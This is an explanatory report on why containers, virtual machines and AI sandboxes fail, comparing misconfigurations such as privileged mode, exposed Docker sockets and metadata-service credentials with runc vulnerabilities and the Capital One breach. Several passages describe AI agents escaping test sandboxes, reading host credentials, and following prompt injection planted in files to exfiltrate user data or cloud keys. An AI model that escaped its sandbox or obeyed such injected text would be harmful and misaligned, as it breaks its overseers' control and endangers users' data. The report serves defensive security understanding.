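# Misconfiguration and software vulnerabilities as causes of container, virtual machine and AI sandbox failures

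## What separates a container or virtual machine from its host, and what counts as a failure?

Containers, virtual machines and sandboxes are ways to run code while limiting what it can reach. Cloud companies use them to run many customers' code on one machine. AI developers use them to confine agents, which are programs in which a language model writes commands and runs them with little supervision. "Sandbox" is the broadest term, covering any environment meant to confine untrusted code or an agent, however it is built.

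The host is the machine, with its operating system, on which the confined code runs. The isolation boundary is whatever should stop that code from reaching the host, other workloads or the outside network, and an isolation failure is any case in which the code gets past it. Some failures come from flaws in the software that enforces the boundary. In others, the software works as designed, but an operator has configured it to allow too much. A patch fixes only the first kind, so anyone who wants to prevent failures needs to know how common each kind is.

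### The parts of a container

A container is a group of ordinary running programs, or processes, with a restricted view of the machine. Solaris and FreeBSD had versions of the idea in the early 2000s and Linux gained one in 2008, but containers became widespread only when products such as Docker made them easy to use. On Linux, a program called a container runtime assembles a container from several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. To open a file or send data, a process makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses.

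Namespaces restrict what a container can see. Chandramouli (2017), in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*, describes them as dividing the kernel's system-wide tables into separate instances, so that each container has its own process list, file system mounts, network stack and host name. The first process in a container is number 1 on that container's list, and processes elsewhere on the machine do not appear there. The division is incomplete because devices have no namespace, and a new mount namespace starts with its parent's view of the files, which the runtime must replace with a separate root file system.

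Control groups limit each container's processor time, memory and disk traffic so that one container cannot starve the rest. Docker notes in its security documentation that they play no role in preventing one container from accessing another's data. They can, however, restrict which devices a container may use, according to Chandramouli.

Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate permissions. A program once had to hold all of those powers or none. Now the network tool ping, for example, can have only the permission it needs to send its packets, and an attacker who exploits a bug in ping gains only that permission. Docker starts containers with a short list of permitted capabilities, which makes root inside a container much weaker than root on the host. However, *Understanding Docker container escapes*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains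 that root in the container is still root on the host unless the operator turns on user namespaces, which map it to an unprivileged account outside. Docker supports that mapping but leaves it off by default.

Two further layers check what a process does. Seccomp, a system-call filter, restricts a container to a list of permitted calls. A well-built list leaves out calls that load kernel modules, reboot the machine or mount file systems. Mandatory access control adds rules on top of ordinary file permissions. SELinux labels processes and files and allows only certain combinations, while AppArmor attaches a profile to each process. An SELinux rule can, for instance, restrict a web server's container to the two standard web ports. The layers overlap on purpose. Docker's standard AppArmor profile forbids mounting file systems even in a container that has the capability to do so, so an operator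 has to both grant the capability and loosen the profile before the container can mount one.

The boundary is therefore a collection of settings that some process has to apply. Docker uses a background service that has full control of the host unless the operator chooses "rootless" mode. Programs send it commands through a local channel called the Docker socket. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the service, because anyone who does can start a container with access to the host's entire file system.

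Large installations manage containers with an orchestrator, which *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) defines as a tool that fetches images, decides which machines will run them and monitors the results. The guidance defines an image as a package of all the files that a container needs. Kubernetes is the best-known orchestrator. The smallest unit it runs is a pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address. A node is a physical or virtual machine that runs pods. A service account is an identity that Kubernetes assigns to the software in a pod, usually with a token that the software presents when it sends requests to the cluster's control interface.

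### The shared kernel and the virtual machine

Namespaces, filters and profiles all rely on the host's kernel, which all containers on the host share. Confined code therefore constantly calls the same software that confines it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, concludes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. An attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory can give a process full root powers, and its namespaces then no longer confine it.

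A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor provides virtual hardware, and a complete operating system runs on top. According to the *Application Container Security Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted in 2017, containers share an operating system, while virtual machines share only the physical hardware and the hypervisor that divides it. Code that takes over the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine, still needs a way through the hypervisor or the virtual devices to reach the host.

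A useful virtual machine has to exchange data with its host. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) lists screen output, files and network traffic, and each of these needs software on the host that processes data from inside the virtual machine. This software can have vulnerabilities. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a review of 118 research papers, cites memory overflows in the graphics and network cards that QEMU, a common open-source emulator, imitates in software. It also reports that one automated testing tool found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities across QEMU and VirtualBox.

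Several designs are meant to shrink that surface. gVisor puts a second, software-only kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which slows the container down. Kata Containers wraps each container in a lightweight virtual machine. Firecracker is a hypervisor program with only a handful of virtual devices, and its machines start in a few hundred milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, reports that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run on Firecracker, as do E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two services that host AI agents. The Trail of Bits test provides some evidence that the smaller surface helps. In it, an AI agent broke out of an ordinary QEMU machine more than once, but against Firecracker it froze the host without getting out.

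Containers very often run inside virtual machines. A virtual machine can still be unsafe if it is misconfigured. An operator can share the host's root file system with it, just as with a container, or leave its management interface poorly protected. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) argues for comparing hardened configurations under a stated threat model, since a carelessly configured virtual machine may provide weaker confinement than a carefully configured container.

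### Three ways out

Security researchers usually mean escape to the host when they say a sandbox has failed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by placing a file on the host, outside all of the container's namespaces. An attempt counts as successful only if the AI model inside the container retrieves the file's text. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. The definition excludes escapes through the hypervisor and attacks that read secrets from hardware behaviour.

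Code can also send data out through an open network path without breaking the boundary around its processes and files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how this happened in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that ran inside a full virtual machine. The agent could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. The agent followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The egress filter, which controls traffic leaving the environment, allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A test that checks only for a file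 on the host would not have recorded this as a failure.

The remaining route is a credential that works somewhere else. A password, key or token inside a container may open a cloud account, a code repository or the controls of a whole cluster, and whoever holds it does not need to attack the container. Programs on a cloud machine can get such credentials by querying its metadata service at an internal address. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt told the agent to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. It was working on the employee's own computer, but keys taken from a container would have been just as valuable, because they work from any machine.

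The last two routes often occur together, because a stolen key has to travel over a network unless the code uses it on the spot. They still need separate defences, since an agent that never receives a key cannot leak it, whatever the network rules allow. *Tracekit Box* treats limits on outgoing connections and the handling of secrets as distinct problems.

### Five causes

A process can reach the host through a kernel bug or through a folder that the operator shared with it. Because the result is the same, knowing that a process reached the host is not enough to tell whether the cause was a software vulnerability or a misconfiguration.

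A misconfiguration is a setting, mount, permission or network path, chosen or left in place by an operator, that opens the boundary even though the software works as designed. The standard example is Docker's privileged mode, a launch option that gives a container access to every device on the host and, as Trail of Bits explains, removes the limits that seccomp, AppArmor and capabilities impose.

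An insecure default is an unsafe setting that the supplier ships and the operator has to change. For example, while Marchand and colleagues were building their benchmark, models twice skipped the weakness planted for them and escaped by using the default remote-login credentials of the surrounding virtual machine.

Credentials cause failures when they leak or when they permit more than their task requires. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) often find applications running under accounts with needlessly high privileges. They point out that an attacker who takes over such an application also gets its privileges.

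A known vulnerability is a software flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available, when an attacker uses it. One example is CVE-2019-5736, identified by its number in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. It affected runc, the small program that Docker and other products use to start containers. A malicious container could overwrite runc on the host and then run code there as root. Docker fixed the flaw in version 18.09.2, but a host with an older version is still vulnerable.

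A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone exploits it. The Trail of Bits tester rebuilt QEMU from its newest source code, which removed the flaws its developers had already fixed. The agent then found new ones and used several in its next escape.

### Where an unpatched flaw belongs

If a company never installs the runc fix and an attacker uses CVE-2019-5736 against it a year later, this counts as a known vulnerability under the definitions above, because runc did something its developers never intended. NSA and CISA would call it a misconfiguration. Their 2023 advisory on the ten most common network misconfigurations includes "poor patch management", with examples of attacks on servers that lacked available updates. The list also covers default settings, excessive privileges and careless handling of credentials, so only the zero-day, of the five causes,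 is clearly outside it.

Both usages are reasonable. The advisory addresses people who defend networks, and installing updates is as much their job as choosing settings. A researcher who wants to know whether the isolation software itself failed has good reason to separate missing updates from bad settings. But the choice of definition can change the result of a count. Suppose that, of ten break-ins, three came through bad settings, six through flaws with an available fix and one through a zero-day. Misconfiguration caused three of the ten on the narrow definition and nine on the broad one. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry on container escape in a public catalogue of threats, avoids the choice by putting software vulnerabilities, excessive permissions and other misconfigurations under a single heading. This is adequate for describing the threat, but it can't be used to work out how many failures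 each cause accounts for.

It can also be unclear whether a fix was "available". In the Trail of Bits test, the agent first targeted a kernel flaw that had been public for a few weeks, and the tester responded by installing every update his Linux distribution offered. The agent then escaped by combining two flaws in a networking library. One was public, but the distribution still shipped the vulnerable version. The library's developers had fixed the other without giving it a CVE number, so nothing marked the fix as urgent for security. An operator who had installed every update on the day it appeared would still have been exposed to both flaws, so "poor patch management" doesn't describe this failure well.

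Some attacks need both a software flaw and a particular setting. MITRE gives CVE-2022-0185, a memory error in the Linux kernel, as an example of container escape. Any local user can exploit it if the host lets unprivileged users create user namespaces. Otherwise, the attacker must already have a powerful administrative capability, which Docker containers lack unless an operator grants it. An incident report that gives the CVE number as the cause may therefore be correct but omit a setting the attack needed.

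## How can code leave a container without exploiting a software flaw?

Operators give many containers access to the host because the software inside needs it. A monitoring tool has to see the host's processes, a build system has to start other containers, and a backup program has to read the host's files. Docker and Kubernetes provide settings for all of these, but some of the settings let any code in the container take control of the host. Updating the host doesn't remove this risk, because the settings are working as documented.

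### Privileged mode and dangerous capabilities

Operators use privileged mode for containers that manage hardware or run their own copy of Docker. Turning on this one setting is quicker than listing the exact devices and capabilities the job needs. The mode gives the container access to the host's devices, including its disk. Root in the container can then mount the disk and change any file on it, including the host's programs and account records.

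Trail of Bits examined a less obvious route in 2019, after the security researcher Felix Wilhelm published a short program that ran a command on the host from a privileged container. Wilhelm's program used a feature of the original version of control groups that lets an administrator name a cleanup program for the kernel to run whenever a group has no processes left. The kernel runs this cleanup program as root on the host, outside any container. If code in a container can change which program the kernel runs, it can substitute its own. The kernel can find the substitute because the container's files are also on the host's disk, under a different path.

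This technique doesn't need everything that privileged mode grants. Trail of Bits found that it requires four conditions. The code must run as root inside the container. The container must have the SYS_ADMIN capability, a broad permission that includes mounting file systems. AppArmor must be off or must allow mounting. The container must also have write access to the special file system through which Linux manages control groups. Many Docker containers run as root, but Docker's defaults rule out the other three conditions.

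Code that has SYS_ADMIN and faces no AppArmor restriction can mount the control-group file system again with write access, and any change it makes there applies to the whole machine. Granting the capability and turning off AppArmor is therefore enough to expose the host, and an operator might do both just to let a program mount a disk.

Recent Linux distributions use the second version of control groups, which lacks this feature, so the technique works on fewer machines than it did in 2019. Other capabilities are also dangerous. One permits loading kernel modules, which run inside the kernel that all the containers share and have full control of the host. Another, SYS_PTRACE, lets a process read and alter the memory of other processes for debugging. The risk is limited if the container can see only its own processes, but serious if the operator has also let it see the host's.

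### The Docker socket and other control interfaces

Some containers need information about other containers. The security firm Quarkslab gives the example of Traefik, a program that uses information from Docker to direct web traffic to the right container. To provide that information, the operator mounts the Docker socket inside Traefik's container. Build servers and management dashboards often have the socket for similar reasons.

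By default, any program that can open Docker's socket can use every administrative function, from listing containers to creating them. Linux checks only whether the program may open the socket, which normally requires running as root or belonging to a designated group. Working from an ordinary Ubuntu container with the socket mounted, Quarkslab ran a command in a neighbouring container, then had Docker download and start an image that an attacker could have prepared. It also described how to create a container with the host's entire file system attached and use it to schedule a job on the host. Trail of Bits notes that an attacker could simply ask Docker for a privileged container.

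Restricting the original container does little to prevent this. Even with no capabilities and a strict system-call filter, the container can usually send a message through a local channel, and the Docker service then carries out the request as root on the host. Mounting the socket as read-only doesn't solve the problem either, because it stops the container from deleting or replacing the socket file but not from sending commands through it.

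The Docker service can also accept commands over a network, which lets operators manage several machines from one place. According to Quarkslab, these connections have no encryption or authentication unless the operator adds them. Anyone who can connect, including code in a container that can reach the host's network address, has the same powers as a program with the socket. Docker moved to a local socket because so many installations were open to the internet, but some operators still turn on the network port.

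Attackers look for these ports automatically. Kinsing, malware reported in April 2020, scanned the internet for poorly protected Docker interfaces. When it found one, it told Docker to start an Ubuntu container, which downloaded cryptocurrency-mining software and spread it to other containers. Docker accepted the request as it would an administrator's, so Kinsing didn't need to break into the host.

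Every Kubernetes node has a similar interface, provided by a program called the kubelet. The kubelet starts and monitors the node's pods and can run commands inside them, which is how an administrator opens a command line in a running pod. If an operator lets the kubelet accept anonymous requests without checking permissions, any program that can connect to it can run commands in every pod on the node.

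Access to the kubelet is a less direct route to the host than access to Docker's interface, because the attacker gets the powers of the existing pods, which may all be tightly restricted. But nodes commonly run monitoring or networking pods with privileged mode or access to host directories, and one such pod is enough to reach the host. The attacker can also collect the credentials in each pod.

### Host directories and shared namespaces

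An operator can mount a directory from the host in a container's file system. Developers do this to edit code on their own machine while it runs in a container, and companies do it to collect logs or keep data after a container stops. Code in the container can change the host's files if the mount is writable and the file permissions allow it.

The danger of giving a container access to host files depends on what the host does with them. Sharing a folder of website photographs puts only the photographs at risk. Other files control what the host runs or who can log in, such as lists of scheduled jobs, start-up scripts and the keys accepted for an account. If code in a container can write to the list of scheduled jobs, it can add an entry that makes the host run the attacker's program outside the container, with whatever privileges that job has.

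File permissions don't stop root in the container from adding a job through a mounted host directory unless the operator has turned on user namespaces. A read-only mount also prevents this, but it can still expose private keys and passwords. Code that copies a login key from a read-only directory may be able to log in to the host over the network.

Operators can also run a container without some of its own namespaces. Monitoring and debugging tools often share the host's process namespace so that they can see everything running on the machine. Code in such a container can see the command that started each program, and these commands sometimes contain passwords. To control the host's processes, the container also needs a permission such as SYS_PTRACE and a security profile that lets it use that permission on them. The code can then alter a program running as root on the host and make it carry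 out the attacker's instructions.

A container that shares the host's network namespace can connect to the host's private local address, which a container with its own network can't reach. Operators share the namespace for tools that manage the machine's network connections, or to avoid the small delay that a separate network adds. Many programs accept connections only from the machine they run on, and their developers sometimes leave out passwords because they assume that local programs are safe. An attacker in the container can then read the data in a database that has no password, or take control of the entire host if an unprotected Docker interface is listening.

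### Service-account tokens

In a Kubernetes cluster, code may be able to reach the host by sending requests to the API server, the cluster's control interface. Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod unless the operator turns this off. The API server checks what the token's account is allowed to do before it acts on a request.

Most applications do not need to control the cluster, and an attacker can do little with a token that has few rights. But some software needs broad rights, and an operator may grant an account full administrative access because working out the exact permissions takes time. Every program in the pod, including an intruder's, can then use that access.

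If the account is allowed to create pods, code in the original container can request a new pod that runs in privileged mode or mounts the host's file system. The cluster starts the pod on one of its nodes, and the attacker uses it to take over that node. If the account is allowed to read the cluster's secrets, the code can collect passwords for databases and cloud services without taking over a node. A cluster policy that rejects privileged pods and host mounts would prevent the node takeover but would not protect the secrets.

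The original container stays intact in both cases. Its code only reads a token file that Kubernetes gave it and sends a request over a network connection that the cluster permits. Stronger isolation around the container, such as a lightweight virtual machine, would not prevent this unless the operator also removed the token or reduced its rights.

### How a metadata service gives away credentials

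Software on a rented cloud machine often has to prove its identity to other services, such as file storage. Developers once saved a long-lived key on each machine for this purpose, but Amazon's metadata service made that unnecessary. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that an administrator attaches a role, or set of permissions, to the machine. Programs then request temporary credentials from an address that works only from inside the machine, and Amazon replaces the credentials frequently.

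In the original version of the metadata service, a program could get the machine's credentials by sending an ordinary web request, with no password. This is safe as long as outsiders can't send requests from the machine, but many programs send requests on behalf of outsiders. For example, a website might fetch a picture from a web address that a user enters. If the user enters the metadata service's address and the website displays the response, the user receives the machine's credentials.

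Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes server-side request forgery (SSRF) as tricking a server into running commands it should never have been able to run. The forged request comes from the server itself, so the metadata service treats it as legitimate.

AWS lists four weaknesses that can let outsiders reach the service: misconfigured web application firewalls, misconfigured web proxies, SSRF flaws in web applications, and machines accidentally set up as open routers. All except the SSRF flaws are misconfigurations. An SSRF flaw is a software vulnerability, but it is in the web application, and the container or virtual machine around it can be working correctly.

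Version 2, which Amazon introduced in 2019, makes this kind of trick harder. A program must first send a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use, to obtain a secret token, and then include the token in each request for credentials. The token lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine that obtained it.

AWS chose these steps after studying how these weaknesses work in practice. It found that the vast majority of misconfigured web application firewalls don't pass on PUT requests. Misconfigured proxies usually add a header (a line of information at the start of a request) that gives the original sender's address. Version 2 doesn't issue a token if that header is present. An attacker using an SSRF flaw can often choose only the address of a request, and so can't send a PUT request or include a token. AWS argues that a simpler defence, requiring one fixed header in every request,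 is weaker because many SSRF flaws let attackers add their own headers.

Version 2 also limits how far the token can travel. Each network packet carries a counter. A machine forwarding the packet lowers the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. Amazon calls the starting value the hop limit, and AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* gives its default as 1. With that default, the token can reach a program on the machine itself, but the machine will discard the packet instead of forwarding it elsewhere.

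A hop limit of 1 has the useful side effect of keeping the token from containers with their own network, because they receive data through the host, which counts as a hop. Some applications in containers legitimately need credentials, though, and AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that the default can cause problems for them. Operators can set the limit to any value up to 64. A reply in *Connect timeout getting IMDSv2 token*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, quotes official advice to use 2 for containers. Otherwise, Amazon's software libraries wait for a reply that never comes and then try version 1.

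AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that machines running Amazon Linux 2023 require version 2 of the instance metadata service but have a hop limit of 2, so that containers can use the service. Unless the operator adds a separate restriction, code in a container on such a machine can request the credentials of the machine's role. A container that shares the host's network can do so even with a limit of 1, because the host doesn't have to forward traffic to it.

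Version 2 mainly protects against outsiders who trick a program into sending a request for them. It offers much less protection against code already running in the container, which can send the PUT request and use the token as a legitimate program would. An operator who runs untrusted code therefore needs to block the metadata address, turn the service off, or give the machine a role with almost no permissions.

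Amazon initially left both versions on. By November 2023, it had announced that new machine types would accept only version 2 by default (InfoQ, 2023). Attackers still look for machines that accept version 1. BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF* describes a campaign from March 13 to 25, 2025, probably by a single attacker, that used SSRF flaws in websites to collect credentials from version 1. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also involved credentials from a metadata service.

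### The 2019 Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, used a cloud machine's credentials to copy data about roughly 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that rented servers from Amazon. She wrote a script that scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon's customers, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling on her sentence.

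The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) states that the script identified servers with misconfigured web application firewalls, which let outside commands reach the servers and run. A web application firewall is supposed to inspect traffic to a website and block attacks. Capital One used the open-source firewall ModSecurity, and a source close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that the misconfiguration let Thompson make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service.

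The metadata service replied with credentials for the firewall's role. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), a court filing by the FBI agent in charge of the case, describes a file containing three commands that Thompson had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. One command obtained the credentials, another used them to list the bank's storage folders, and the last copied the contents of folders that the role could read. The file also listed more than 700 folders, whose names matched the bank's. Capital One tested the commands and found that they worked.

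The role's permissions made the theft possible. Krebs on Security reported that the firewall could list and read the files in any of the bank's folders. Martini mentions access only to "certain" folders, but these included folders of credit card applications, which a firewall has no obvious reason to read. Capital One told the FBI that the role didn't normally list storage folders.

Capital One's logs show an attempt to reach its data on March 12. On March 22, someone used the firewall's role to list the folders several times and began copying files. Some of these commands came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The bank dates the theft to March 22 and 23. Its logs had recorded activity that was abnormal for the firewall, but it didn't discover the breach until July, almost four months later, after an outsider emailed to report that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub.

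Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. Thompson also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In 2021 the bank found another 4,700 Social Security numbers in the stolen files. Encrypting or replacing some sensitive information had limited the damage, but the bank had not done this for most of the application data. Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019* puts the total at nearly 30 gigabytes.

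The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, including Capital One, and data from at least 30. She also used some customers' accounts to create new servers and mine cryptocurrency at the customers' expense. The court put the total damage at $40 million or more. It noted that she downloaded data "if the credentials permitted", so narrower permissions may have protected some of the organisations that lost credentials but no data, though the court did not say how many.

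Martini and the Department of Justice both blame a misconfigured firewall. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Amazon's cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, also blamed the firewall's settings and added that Capital One had probably given the role broader permissions than it intended. He wrote that Amazon believed the attacker had used SSRF, but that it "was not the primary factor".

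Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought that Amazon shared the responsibility. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they asked for a federal investigation into whether the company had been negligent. They argued that Amazon knew, or should have known, that attackers could use SSRF against its service. According to CRN, they claimed that Google had required protection against such attacks since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. Amazon called the letter "baseless" and replied that someone with Thompson's level of access could have used other methods.

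Whether Amazon was right depends on what the firewall let Thompson do. If it only relayed her requests, a service that required version 2 would probably have stopped her, since Amazon's study found that such firewalls rarely pass on PUT requests. If she could run her own commands on the server, she could have obtained a token and continued. According to the court documents, commands reached the server and ran there, but Krebs on Security describes a relay, so it's unclear from the public record which she could do. Either way, Capital One couldn't have turned on version 2 in March 2019, because Amazon released it only after the breach. The bank could have protected the data by fixing the firewall or limiting the role.

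The breach is also hard to classify by cause. Wiz calls the weakness an SSRF "vulnerability" in ModSecurity, which suggests a software flaw, while the indictment describes it as a customer's misconfiguration. Under the definitions used here, the breach combined a misconfigured firewall with a role that had too many permissions. The metadata service didn't require a password, which made both mistakes easier to exploit. None of the accounts suggests that Thompson broke through the virtual machine's isolation.

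The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) said the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving important systems to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates the failure to about 2015 and criticises the bank's network controls and handling of security alerts. The OCC also found that internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and that the board had not held managers to account for some that the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order required it to improve its network defences and its management of vulnerabilities and configuration in containers.

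## How do container runtime vulnerabilities work, and have attackers used them?

A container can fail even if its operator has given it no dangerous access, because the software that sets it up may have a flaw. Docker and Kubernetes normally use runc to set up containers, and runc usually runs as root on the host. During setup, runc handles files from an image that a stranger may have written. If an attacker can get runc to use the wrong file, runc will use it with the host administrator's powers.

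To exploit an outdated copy of runc, an attacker therefore also needs someone to start a container from the attacker's image, or to run a new command in a container the attacker already controls. A company that runs only its own images may never start a container from an attacker's image, but a hosting or build service may start containers from images supplied by every customer.

### Overwriting runc in 2019

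runc's developers announced CVE-2019-5736 on February 11, 2019. Linux gives every process a link to the program file that it is running. When runc enters a container to start something there, this link leads to the copy of runc on the host. As Reeves, Tian and colleagues explain in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, a malicious image could use the link to replace runc with the attacker's code. The host then ran that code as root the next time an administrator started a container.

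In *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, wrote that the attack worked if an operator either created a container from the attacker's image or ran a command as root in an existing container whose files the attacker had been able to change. The command itself could be harmless, so an administrator who opened a command line in a hacked container to investigate it could have given the attacker control of the host.

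Docker's default AppArmor profile did not block the attack. On the Fedora Linux distribution, SELinux blocked it for some container packages but not others, depending on the label each package gave its containers. User namespaces blocked it, but Docker leaves them off by default, so most operators had to install the update.

Sarai had planned to wait a week before publishing exploit code, to give operators time to patch, but he released it after two days. He explained in *Re* (2019), a reply on the same mailing list, that someone else had already posted a working example and that the flaw's discoverers had outlined the method on their blog. This kind of proof-of-concept code shows that an attack works, but not that anyone has used it against a victim. Neither of Sarai's messages mentions a victim.

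### Leaky Vessels in 2024

On January 31, 2024, the security firm Snyk announced four flaws it called Leaky Vessels. The most important, CVE-2024-21626, was in runc. When a process opens a file or directory, the kernel gives it a number, called a file descriptor, to use in later requests. A process with the descriptor can use the file without looking it up by name, even if the file is outside the container's view of the file system.

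While setting up a container, runc opened a directory on the host and kept its file descriptor, a reference to the open directory, for too long. An image could set that descriptor as its working directory, the folder in which a program starts, and the container's first program would then start in the host's file system. In *runc* (2024), Sarai explained that runc closed its descriptors before running the container's program, but only after setting the working directory, which still gave the program access to the host.

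Some versions of the attack needed a malicious image, while others worked from inside a running container when an administrator used runc to run another command there. The security firm Kodem's *CVE-2024-21626* reproduces the maintainers' view that the second group was arguably more dangerous in practice, despite its lower severity scores. The attacker could wait for routine maintenance instead of having to persuade someone to run an unfamiliar image.

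Configuration settings gave less protection than they had in 2019. Sarai wrote that user namespaces and SELinux would reduce the damage from an escape but not prevent it. The only general workaround was to run only trusted images and never use runc to run commands in existing containers. Administrators rely on such commands to diagnose problems, so for most of them the practical fix was to install runc 1.1.12.

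The other three flaws were in BuildKit, the part of Docker that builds images. BuildKit follows a Dockerfile, a text file that lists the steps for making an image. *Container Escape*, by the security firm Palo Alto Networks (2024), explains how each flaw worked:

- CVE-2024-23651 depended on timing. BuildKit checked that a path was an ordinary directory and then mounted it, and an attacker could replace the directory with a link to host files between the two steps. Palo Alto Networks considered this almost impossible in practice, since the gap lasted a few milliseconds at most and the attacker couldn't control when it occurred.
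- CVE-2024-23652 was in the code that cleans up temporary directories after a build. A malicious Dockerfile could make BuildKit delete files on the host.
- CVE-2024-23653 was a missing permission check, which let a build start a container with privileges that the operator had not approved.

The last of these shows how a software flaw can produce the same result as a bad setting. The attacker got a privileged container and could escape it the same way as any other privileged container. But the operator had never turned on privileged mode, so a review of the settings would have found nothing wrong.

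Nisimi, of the cloud security company Orca, pointed out in *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (2024) that developers can trigger the flaws even if nothing in their own Dockerfile is malicious. Most images start from a base image that somebody else made, which can contain instructions that take effect only when another person builds on it.

Orca's scans found that 60% of organisations were vulnerable to the runc flaw and 28% to the BuildKit flaws. These figures count organisations, so they don't show what share of containers was at risk. An organisation with a vulnerable version was safe from most of these attacks if it never built or ran an untrusted image.

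Orca had not detected any attacks. CISA assessed the runc flaw in April 2024 and recorded only proof-of-concept code, according to GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database. The database's entry, last updated in September 2026, still has that assessment, although CISA may not have reassessed the flaw since.

### Three more runc flaws in November 2025

Linux presents many of the kernel's settings as files in the /proc directory. Some of these settings affect the whole machine, even if a process changes them from inside a container. One names a program for the kernel to run when a process crashes. The kernel runs this program as root on the host, as it does the cleanup program in Wilhelm's 2019 technique. To keep processes in a container from changing such settings, runc hides the dangerous files or makes them read-only.

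On November 5, 2025, runc's developers released fixes for three ways around that protection. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains the first, CVE-2025-31133. runc hides a file by covering it with an empty device taken from inside the container. If an attacker replaces the device with a link to a dangerous file at the right moment, runc makes that file writable. CVE-2025-52565 allows the same attack on the device that serves as the container's console.

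The third flaw, CVE-2025-52881, affected how runc writes to files in /proc. To apply AppArmor and SELinux restrictions, runc writes a label to one of these files. An attacker could redirect the write to a file where it had no effect, which left the container without those restrictions. The attacker could also redirect it to a dangerous file, causing runc to change the setting that file controls while acting as root on the host.

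Sarai's analysis shows that no single default setting stopped all three:

| Flaw | Default AppArmor profile | Default SELinux policy | Stronger settings that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Blocks it in Docker and Podman | Doesn't block it | User namespaces, or not running as root in the container |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Doesn't block it | Should block it | User namespaces, or not running as root in the container |
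| CVE-2025-52881 | Doesn't block the full attack | Doesn't block the full attack | Rootless containers, which block most of the harmful writes |

AppArmor and SELinux protect less than the first two rows suggest, because an attacker could use the third flaw to remove their restrictions and then use one of the other two. User namespaces are more dependable against the first two flaws because they rely on ordinary file permissions, which the third flaw doesn't remove.

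Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc, and the other affected almost every version. But all the attacks required a container with a custom mount configuration. A Dockerfile can request one, so the danger was greatest for services that build or run other people's images. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, made the same point in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) and considered the risk much lower for companies that use a controlled set of vetted images. It warned that in a shared cluster, an attacker who escaped could take over the node's kubelet and then every pod on the node.

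SecurityWeek's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*, published the week after the announcement, reported no evidence of attacks. But runc's developers had already discussed the danger behind the third flaw publicly at conferences, and were working on a broader fix when researchers reported the flaw. An attacker who followed those discussions could have looked for it too.

Developers of other runtimes disagreed about whether such bugs were vulnerabilities. Two similar programs, youki and crun, had comparable flaws, and their developers prepared fixes. LXC, an older container system, appeared to have similar bugs, but its developers regard any container without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure. Under that policy, an escape from such a container results from an unsafe configuration, so a bug that counts as a software flaw in runc could count as a misconfiguration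 in LXC.

A smaller runc flaw followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rated it low severity because a malicious image could make only limited changes to the host's files. Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* explains that the image could make runc delete files with a particular name or create a fixed set of links in a host directory. Docker users were safe because Docker adds a read-only layer that covers the malicious part of the image. Podman and containerd, another widely used container manager, don't add this layer, so operators with the same version of runc could have different exposure.

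### What the escapes have in common

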